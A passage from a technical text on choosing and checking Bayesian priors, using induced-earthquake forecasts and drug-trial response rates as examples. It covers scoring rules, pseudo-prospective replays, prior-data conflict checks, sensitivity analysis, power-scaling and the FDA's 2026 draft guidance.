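This is useful for comparing the gamma prior with a rival, such as a Student-t forecast like the one used earlier for Basel's a_fb and b, but for the logarithm of τ and with four degrees of freedom. The Student-t's 90% intervals contain all six values, which the gamma's do not. But their upper ends are between 66 and 226 days, and that width lowers its log score. Its total is −17.2, slightly worse than the gamma's −17.0, and each prior scores better in three of the six cases, so the scores give no reason to prefer either.

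Four of the six percentiles in the table for the gamma prior are below the 10th or above the 90th, where we would expect about one. Those for the rival prior are all between the 12th and the 87th. This suggests that the gamma prior is too narrow, as we might expect when a method fits a shape and rate to five values and treats them as exact. For a decision about safety, that is a reason to use the wider prior despite the tie.

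Other proper scores penalize errors differently. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. *The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025), which describes software for testing earthquake forecasts, recommends it for rare events. However, it can penalize bad forecasts of rare events too lightly. Suppose 1% of injections cause damage, and one forecaster always says 1% while another says 0.01%. The second forecaster understates the risk a hundredfold, yet their average Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.0099 and 0.0100. Their average log scores are −0.056 and −0.092, which penalizes the second forecaster much more clearly.

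The *continuous ranked probability score*, which Zhong uses for earthquake counts, adds up squared errors in the forecast's cumulative probabilities:

Σ [F(k) − 1(N ≤ k)]²

where F(k) is the forecast probability of at most k earthquakes, N is the actual number, and the second term is 1 if N is at most k and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A forecast concentrated near the right number does well even if it narrowly misses, whereas the log score looks only at the probability of the exact number. The log score can also be minus infinity, which happens whenever the truth is outside a beta prior's limits. No success elsewhere can make up for that. This is harsh, but a forecaster who declares something impossible should expect it.

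### Replaying past sequences

Seismologists call a replay a *pseudo-prospective* test. They calibrate a model on data up to a certain time, then forecast what came next. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) warns that replays can subtly break the rule against using later data. For an injection, the analyst should use the operator's original plan, the earthquake list as it stood at the time of the forecast, and a prior fitted only to earlier cases. At Basel, that leaves only two values of τ for fitting the prior.

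Király-Proag, Zechar and colleagues built a test bench of this kind in *Validating induced seismicity forecast models* (2016), because most models for induced earthquakes had been tuned on complete data sets and nobody had checked their forecasts. They replayed the data from Basel and from a 2004 stimulation at Soultz, recalibrating two models, SaSS and HySei, every six hours and forecasting the next three days. SaSS is mainly statistical and makes the number of earthquakes proportional to the volume injected, while HySei simulates water pressure spreading through the rock.

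Neither model was better overall. SaSS was better at forecasting where earthquakes would occur, and HySei was better at forecasting how many would occur after pumping stopped. Both predicted far too few earthquakes around the time pumping stopped, and both gave a very small probability to Basel's largest earthquake, which had a magnitude of 3.1.

SaSS also shows what happens when a generic value replaces a prior. In its formula for the tail, p sets how quickly the earthquakes die away, but p can't be estimated from the data until the tail has begun. SaSS therefore started with p = 2, a value suggested by earlier research, and never went lower. At Basel the calculated values were always below 2, so the model used 2 throughout and still predicted far too many late earthquakes. Because p = 2 already gave a faster decay than the data suggested, the formula itself was probably wrong, and a full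 prior on p would not have corrected the forecast.

The ranking at Basel depended on how Király-Proag and colleagues averaged the *information gain*, the advantage in log score per earthquake. SaSS was significantly better by the ordinary mean, but HySei was significantly better by the median or by a mean that gives outliers less weight. They recommend reporting several averages. For choosing a prior, the ordinary mean is better because it corresponds to the total log score. The alternatives give less weight to surprising events, which are often the ones a safety forecast is meant to anticipate. An analyst should choose the average before seeing the ranking.

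Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, found that model rankings also depend on how to score cases where the real number of earthquakes exceeds every simulation, which would make the log score minus infinity. They replayed natural earthquakes in south-western China month by month from 2000 to 2023, with 100,000 simulations per month. They compared two models of how earthquakes trigger one another, one with the same background rate everywhere and one with a rate that varied from place to place. For the cases outside the simulated range, they tried extending the simulated distribution with a power law, assigning a fixed minimum probability, and excluding the cases. The power law was the most reliable. Excluding the cases seems the worst option for a safety forecast, since it removes the forecaster's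 biggest failures.

The model with the varying background rate did better where there were many earthquakes, but where there were few, the result of the comparison was mostly chance. If that can happen in a 24-year experiment, a forecaster with six injections should not expect to find the best prior by comparing scores. A more modest question, such as how much earlier data a forecast needs, is easier to answer. In a replay of aftershocks, Zhong found that forecasts became reliable only once the earlier data included at least one large earthquake and its aftershocks.

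A recent injection replay has similar limits. In *The 2022 hydraulic stimulation at Utah FORGE*, Lanza, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) replayed the third stage of a stimulation at a research site in Utah and concluded that physics-based models show promise for stable forecasts of the earthquake rate. They used earthquake data that people had checked by hand, which is cleaner than what an operator has during pumping. One stage may also be a poor guide to the next. The three stages took place in the same well within five days, yet the estimated b fell from 1.95 to 1.36 and then to 1.14. The first estimate had a standard error of only 0.16, so a prior based on it alone would have made the third stage's estimate look almost impossible. Some of the change may be due to the instruments, since the full network was working only for the third stage.

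### Forecasts published before the event

An advance forecast is the strongest test, because nobody can tune it to the outcome. The forecaster publishes the full distribution with a date, the list of past cases, the limits, the code and the scoring rule. The forecast should also cover changes of plan. At Geldinganes, the leak and the altered injection made it hard to tell how well the forecasts had done. Separate forecasts for several possible injection volumes would have made part of the assessment easier.

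Gischig and colleagues calculated the largest earthquake magnitude to expect for a range of injected volumes at five stages of work in two Swiss underground laboratories. The first forecast relied on data from deep injections around the world. For 100 cubic metres, its median curve gave a 63% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 1.75, but the largest earthquakes in the first laboratory were far smaller. By the third forecast, the magnitude with the same chance of being exceeded had fallen to about −2, which agreed well with the next experiments.

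This evidence is weaker than it looks. The original 2016 forecast weighted all the cases equally, but Gischig and colleagues recalculated it with weights they chose later. By the third forecast, stimulations at the same laboratory carried 75% of the weight. Local data improved the later forecasts, but the first one failed, which shows that past cases can mislead when they differ from the new one in depth and scale.

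In 2016, Oklahoma ordered a 40% cut in the volume of wastewater injected in the areas most prone to earthquakes. *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* reports that Langenbruch and Zoback correctly predicted a significant fall in earthquakes. But any model in which earthquakes increase with the injected volume would have predicted a fall, so the result supports that relationship far more than any particular prior.

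Advance tests become informative when forecasters make them routinely. Li and colleagues describe a platform that has published monthly to yearly forecasts for south-western China since June 2024. New injections happen much less often than once a month, so operators would need to publish a forecast for every project, including those they expect to be quiet, and score them all together. If they published only the forecasts that turned out interesting, the record would have the same selection bias as the six experiments.

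## Checking the prior against new data and reporting it

The forecaster can compare data from the new case with what the prior predicted. If the prior made the data very unlikely, there is a *prior-data conflict*, which the posterior alone may not reveal. Suppose a drug's response rate has the prior Beta(7.61, 14.14), with a mean of 0.35, and 30 of 40 patients respond. The posterior has a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.73, which contains neither the prior mean nor the observed rate of 0.75. Yet its standard deviation is 0.062, almost the same as the 0.060 it would have been if 14 patients had responded, as the prior predicted. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) describes this insensitivity to conflict as a known weakness of conjugate priors.

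### Box's prior predictive check

The statistician George Box proposed the standard check in 1980. It uses the *prior predictive distribution*, which averages the probability of each possible result y over the prior:

m(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

The p-value is the total probability of all results that are no more probable than the observed one:

p = P[m(Y) ≤ m(observed y)]

A small p-value means that the data are surprising under the prior. Penn applies the check to the prior above after 18 of 40 patients respond. For a beta prior and a count of successes, m(y) is the beta-binomial distribution, so the exact calculation is short:

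1. The prior predicts 14 responses on average, with a standard deviation of 5.0. The probability of exactly 18 is 5.4%.
2. Every result above 18 is less probable than that. Together, the results from 18 to 40 have a probability of 23.9%.
3. On the other side, 9 responses are slightly more probable than 18, but 8 are less probable. The results from 0 to 8 have a probability of 13.6%.
4. The p-value is the sum, 0.375.

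Some analysts double the smaller tail instead, which gives 0.478. Neither figure suggests a conflict.

Penn's software package, *bayprior*, uses a normal approximation by default. It divides the gap between the observed rate and the prior mean by their combined standard deviation:

z = (0.45 − 0.35) / √(0.10² + 0.0787²) = 0.79

where 0.0787 is the standard error of the observed rate. The two-sided p-value is 0.43. The package can also do the exact calculation, but Penn's paper does not print the result.

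The paper also reports a "surprise index" of 0.786, but that number is z. Penn's formula for the index divides the gap by the prior's standard deviation alone, which gives 0.10/0.10, or 1.0. The paper's second example also reports z as the index, so anyone quoting the index should recalculate it. The package prints five measures of conflict, but Penn points out that they all depend on the same gap and the same two spreads, so agreement among them is not extra evidence.

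### What the check can miss

With a threshold of 5%, the exact check reports a conflict in this example only if 4 or fewer patients respond, or 25 or more. If the prior is right, that happens 3.9% of the time. The normal approximation also flags 5 and 24, which raises the false alarm rate to 6.7%.

The check often misses real problems. If the true response rate were 60%, above the prior's 95% interval, the check would find a conflict only 44% of the time with 40 patients. With five patients, it finds a conflict only if all five respond. More data help up to a point. Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, cite a proof that as data accumulate, the p-value approaches the prior probability of all values whose prior density is no higher than that of the true value. With unlimited data, the check therefore measures how far out in the prior's tail the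 true value lies.

For event rates, the check can fail to detect that a prior is too pessimistic. With the prior Gamma(1,50) for damaging earthquakes per year, the probability of k or more events in ten years is (1/6)ᵏ. Two events give a p-value of 0.028, which indicates a conflict with the prior. But zero is always the most probable count under this prior, so a record without events gives a p-value of 1, even after 500 years.

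A more common method, the *posterior predictive check*, compares the data with predictions from the updated distribution. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) explains that this check is conservative because it uses the data twice. For example, when 30 of 40 patients respond, the probability of a result at least that high is only 0.14% under the prior but 9% under the posterior. The posterior has already shifted towards the data, so the conflict with the prior seems to disappear.

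### Finding the cause

A conflict can mean that the model is wrong, the data are bad, the prior is wrong or the case is unusual. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, advise checking the model first, because changing the prior can't fix a model that doesn't fit. Suppose the first 18 patients respond and the next 22 do not. The total is still 18 of 40 and Box's p-value is still 0.375, but a constant response rate is no longer believable. This is why Evans and Moshonov, who refined Box's method in 2006, base the check of the prior only on the part of the data that affects the likelihood, here the total. The analyst can use the rest, such as the order of the responses, to test the model. For a model in which earthquakes arrive at a constant rate, Evans and Zheng's version of this test checks whether the counts in equal periods are more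 uneven than expected by chance. If they are, the analyst needs a different formula for the rate.

The next step is to check the records. A relaxation time entered in hours instead of days would look like a conflict with the prior, and so might an injection that did not go as planned, like the one at Geldinganes. The remedy is to correct the data or the case description and leave the prior unchanged.

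The prior may contain a mistake, such as a rate entered as a scale or past cases of the wrong kind. Nott and colleagues describe a prior based on an earlier experiment whose results turn out to have been misreported. They see no difficulty in replacing it with a prior based on the corrected results, even though the new data prompted the search for the error. The correction would have been right whatever the new data showed.

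If no error turns up, the case may be unusual. Basel's response to injection was far stronger than that of the other sites, and such cases should occur occasionally even when the prior is sound. The analyst can keep the prior for this forecast, report how much it affects the result, and add the case to the list for the next forecast. A single conflict isn't enough to tell whether the case is rare or the prior was too narrow, but experts and small samples often produce ranges that are too narrow, so the analyst should take that possibility seriously.

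### Why a rule for changing the prior has to come first

Once analysts have seen the data, they can find reasons to distrust a prior whose result they dislike. Suppose the response-rate prior is correct, but an analyst who hopes the drug works drops the prior and reports the observed rate whenever more than 14 of the 40 patients respond, and keeps the prior otherwise. The reported rates will be 1.8 percentage points too high on average, even though each decision might sound reasonable.

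A rule written beforehand removes most of this freedom. It should specify the check, the threshold, when the analyst will run the check, and which prior will replace the original after a conflict. Timing matters because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A robust mixture prior has a similar rule built in, since it shifts weight to a vague component when the data disagree with the informative one.

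Evans and Jang's work offers a way to choose the replacement before the data arrive. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) calls one prior weakly informative relative to another if it would produce fewer conflicts. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) expresses this as the share of conflicts avoided:

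1 − P(conflict with the weaker prior) / P(conflict with the original)

where both probabilities refer to data simulated from the original prior. For the drug example, take a fallback with the same mean but half the weight, Beta(3.81, 7.07). It conflicts only with 2 or fewer responses, or 27 or more. The probability of a conflict falls from 3.9% to 1.1%, so the fallback avoids about 71% of them.

The replacement prior needs its own check, and weakening a prior can also change its mean. Evans and Zheng suggest reducing the rate of a gamma prior to spread it out. Halving the rate of Gamma(1,50) raises the p-value for two earthquakes in ten years from 0.028 to 0.082, but it also doubles the expected number of earthquakes.

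No rule can anticipate every cause of a conflict between the prior and the data, and Nott and colleagues argue that choosing a response always requires judgement. An analyst who departs from the rule should therefore report the results under both the original and new priors and explain the change.

### Whether the decision depends on the prior

A prior can agree with the data and still determine the decision. A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors. Suppose that a trial succeeds if there is at least a 95% probability that the response rate exceeds 30%, and 18 of 40 patients respond:

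| Prior | Estimated response rate | Probability that it exceeds 30% | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: mean 0.35, standard deviation 0.10 | 41.5% | 97.0% | Yes |
| Standard deviation 0.05 | 38.1% | 97.4% | Yes |
| Standard deviation 0.15 | 43.1% | 97.3% | Yes |
| Mean 0.45 | 45.0% | 99.4% | Yes |
| Mean 0.25 | 38.9% | 92.0% | No |
| Sceptical: mean 0.20, standard deviation 0.08 | 35.6% | 83% | No |
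| Flat | 45.2% | 98.0% | Yes |

The prior's mean matters much more here than its width. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the decision changes if the prior mean is below about 0.30. Reporting this threshold is more useful than reporting a range of estimates, because readers can judge whether a mean below 0.30 would have been reasonable. The sceptical prior is based on one that Penn uses as a stress test. Penn gives no standard deviation for it, but the published conflict p-value of 0.026 implies one of about 0.08.

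Penn's sensitivity analysis varies a prior pooled from two experts, and the probability that the response rate exceeds 30% ranges from 0.71 to 1. Penn concludes that none of these priors would change a regulatory decision. That seems wrong for a trial that requires a probability of 0.95, since it would succeed with some of the priors and fail with others.

When a prior comes from past cases, the analyst should also remove each case in turn and recompute the results. Removing any one of the 13 stimulations used for Geldinganes leaves the expected largest magnitude between 2.0 and 2.4. But the upper end of the 5–95% range is above magnitude 4 only when Cooper Basin is included. A city that allowed at most a 5% chance of a magnitude above 4 would therefore accept or reject the project depending on whether that one case was included.

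The limits of a beta prior need a separate test, because small changes to a and b still give zero probability to values outside those limits. An upper limit of −1 on a_fb, for example, would have ruled out Basel's value. If a wider limit changes the decision, the analyst needs a physical reason for using the narrower one.

### Power-scaling

Trying many priors takes time when the model is slow to fit. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a quicker test, which raises the prior density to a power α close to 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. For the two families used here, the result stays in the same family:

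Beta(a,b) becomes Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1)

Gamma(a,b) becomes Gamma(αa − α + 1, αb)

The analyst does the same to the likelihood, which is like having more or fewer data, and compares the effects. For more complicated models, the method reweights random draws from the original posterior, so there is usually no need to fit the model again. The table uses powers of 2 and ½ to make the changes easy to see:

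| | Response rate, after 18 of 40 | Damaging earthquakes, after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 41.5% | One in 60 years |
| Prior to the power 2 | 39.5% | One in 110 years |
| Prior to the power ½ | 43.0% | One in 35 years |
| Likelihood to the power 2 | 42.9% | One in 70 years |
| Likelihood to the power ½ | 39.8% | One in 55 years |

In the drug example, strengthening the prior and strengthening the data move the estimate in opposite directions by similar amounts. Kallioinen and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of conflict between the prior and the data. In the earthquake example, the prior matters much more than the data, which means the data are weak.

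Their software measures how far the whole posterior moves and flags values of 0.05 or more. For a normal distribution, a value of 0.05 corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. Doubling α in the drug example moves the mean by 0.31 posterior standard deviations, so the prior is close to the threshold even though the data were not surprising under Box's check. Both results can hold because the prior is worth 22 patients, enough to influence a trial of 40, and the data differ from it by no more than chance would often produce.

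The method is best at finding priors that influence the result unintentionally. Kallioinen and colleagues, for example, predicted body fat from 13 measurements and gave all 13 coefficients the same prior. The software flagged only the wrist coefficient. Wrist sizes vary so little that this coefficient has to be large, and the prior had pulled it towards zero. With priors scaled to each measurement, the coefficient changed from −1.45 to −1.86. Kallioinen and colleagues say that changing the prior might have been wrong if the original had expressed real knowledge, and they advise against adjusting priors until the software flags nothing.

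Power-scaling also has limitations. It leaves a flat prior unchanged, can't move a prior's centre independently of its spread, and can't extend the range of values the prior allows. In a hierarchical model, the analyst should scale only the prior on the hyperparameters, since scaling the lower levels too changes the same quantities twice.

### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

The FDA published its draft guidance on Bayesian trials on 12 January 2026 and asked for comments by 13 March, before starting work on the final version. Penn's paper of 7 October 2026 still calls it a draft. The guidance is not binding, and companies can use other approaches that satisfy the law. Its section on priors is still a useful standard for forecasters in other fields.

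The FDA wants the company to specify the full prior in the trial's protocol and justify it there. If the prior uses outside information, the company should explain why that information is relevant and whether a trial without it would be feasible. It should set the rules for choosing sources before searching for them, include evidence that the drug may not work, and explain why it excluded any source. The FDA adds that choosing the method of borrowing before seeing the results of the trials it draws on can help. An earthquake forecaster could similarly choose past sites before looking at their values of a_fb.

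The company should also document each assumption behind the prior and the evidence for it. If it plans to ask experts how much to borrow, it should consult the agency and fix the procedure beforehand. It should simulate the trial with a wide range of true effects, including no effect, to show how a conflict between the prior and the new data would change the results.

To measure the prior's influence, the FDA suggests reporting the estimate from the prior alone and the prior's effective sample size, over the whole plausible range of outcomes, and comparing that sample size with the trial's. In the drug example, the prior supplies 22 of 62 patients' worth of information, or 35%. The agency advises against measuring influence by the rise in the false-positive rate. That calculation assumes the drug has no effect, which contradicts a prior that makes an effect likely. It also doesn't account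 for how some methods borrow less when the new data disagree with the prior.

The plan should include sensitivity analyses with other reasonable priors, especially if the main prior is strong. The final report should give the results of these analyses, assess any conflict between the prior and the new data, and show the results with different amounts of borrowing. Ji lists reproducible computation as one of the draft's four main practical messages, and the FDA asks for the code, the software version, and the random seeds for simulation methods that need them.

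The guidance sets no p-value threshold for declaring a conflict between the prior and new data, and no maximum effective sample size, so a company could follow every recommendation and still choose a prior that is too strong. Its main benefit is that reviewers can see and challenge the choice.

### What a reader needs to judge a prior

A reader who was not involved in building a prior needs the following information to judge it:

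- the exact quantity and its units, the distribution with all its parameters (including whether a gamma uses a rate or a scale), and the reason for any limits
- the date on which the analyst fixed the prior, and which of the new data already existed
- every past case used or rejected, with the selection rule and the original source of each estimate
- the questions put to experts, their separate answers, and the cases they already knew
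- the method and code that turned this information into a distribution
- what the prior predicts for something observable, such as the number of responses in 40 patients
- the prior's effective sample size, or the result with a flat prior for comparison
- the result of the conflict check, the rule set beforehand, and any later change to the prior
- the smallest reasonable change to the prior, its limits or its cases that would reverse the decision
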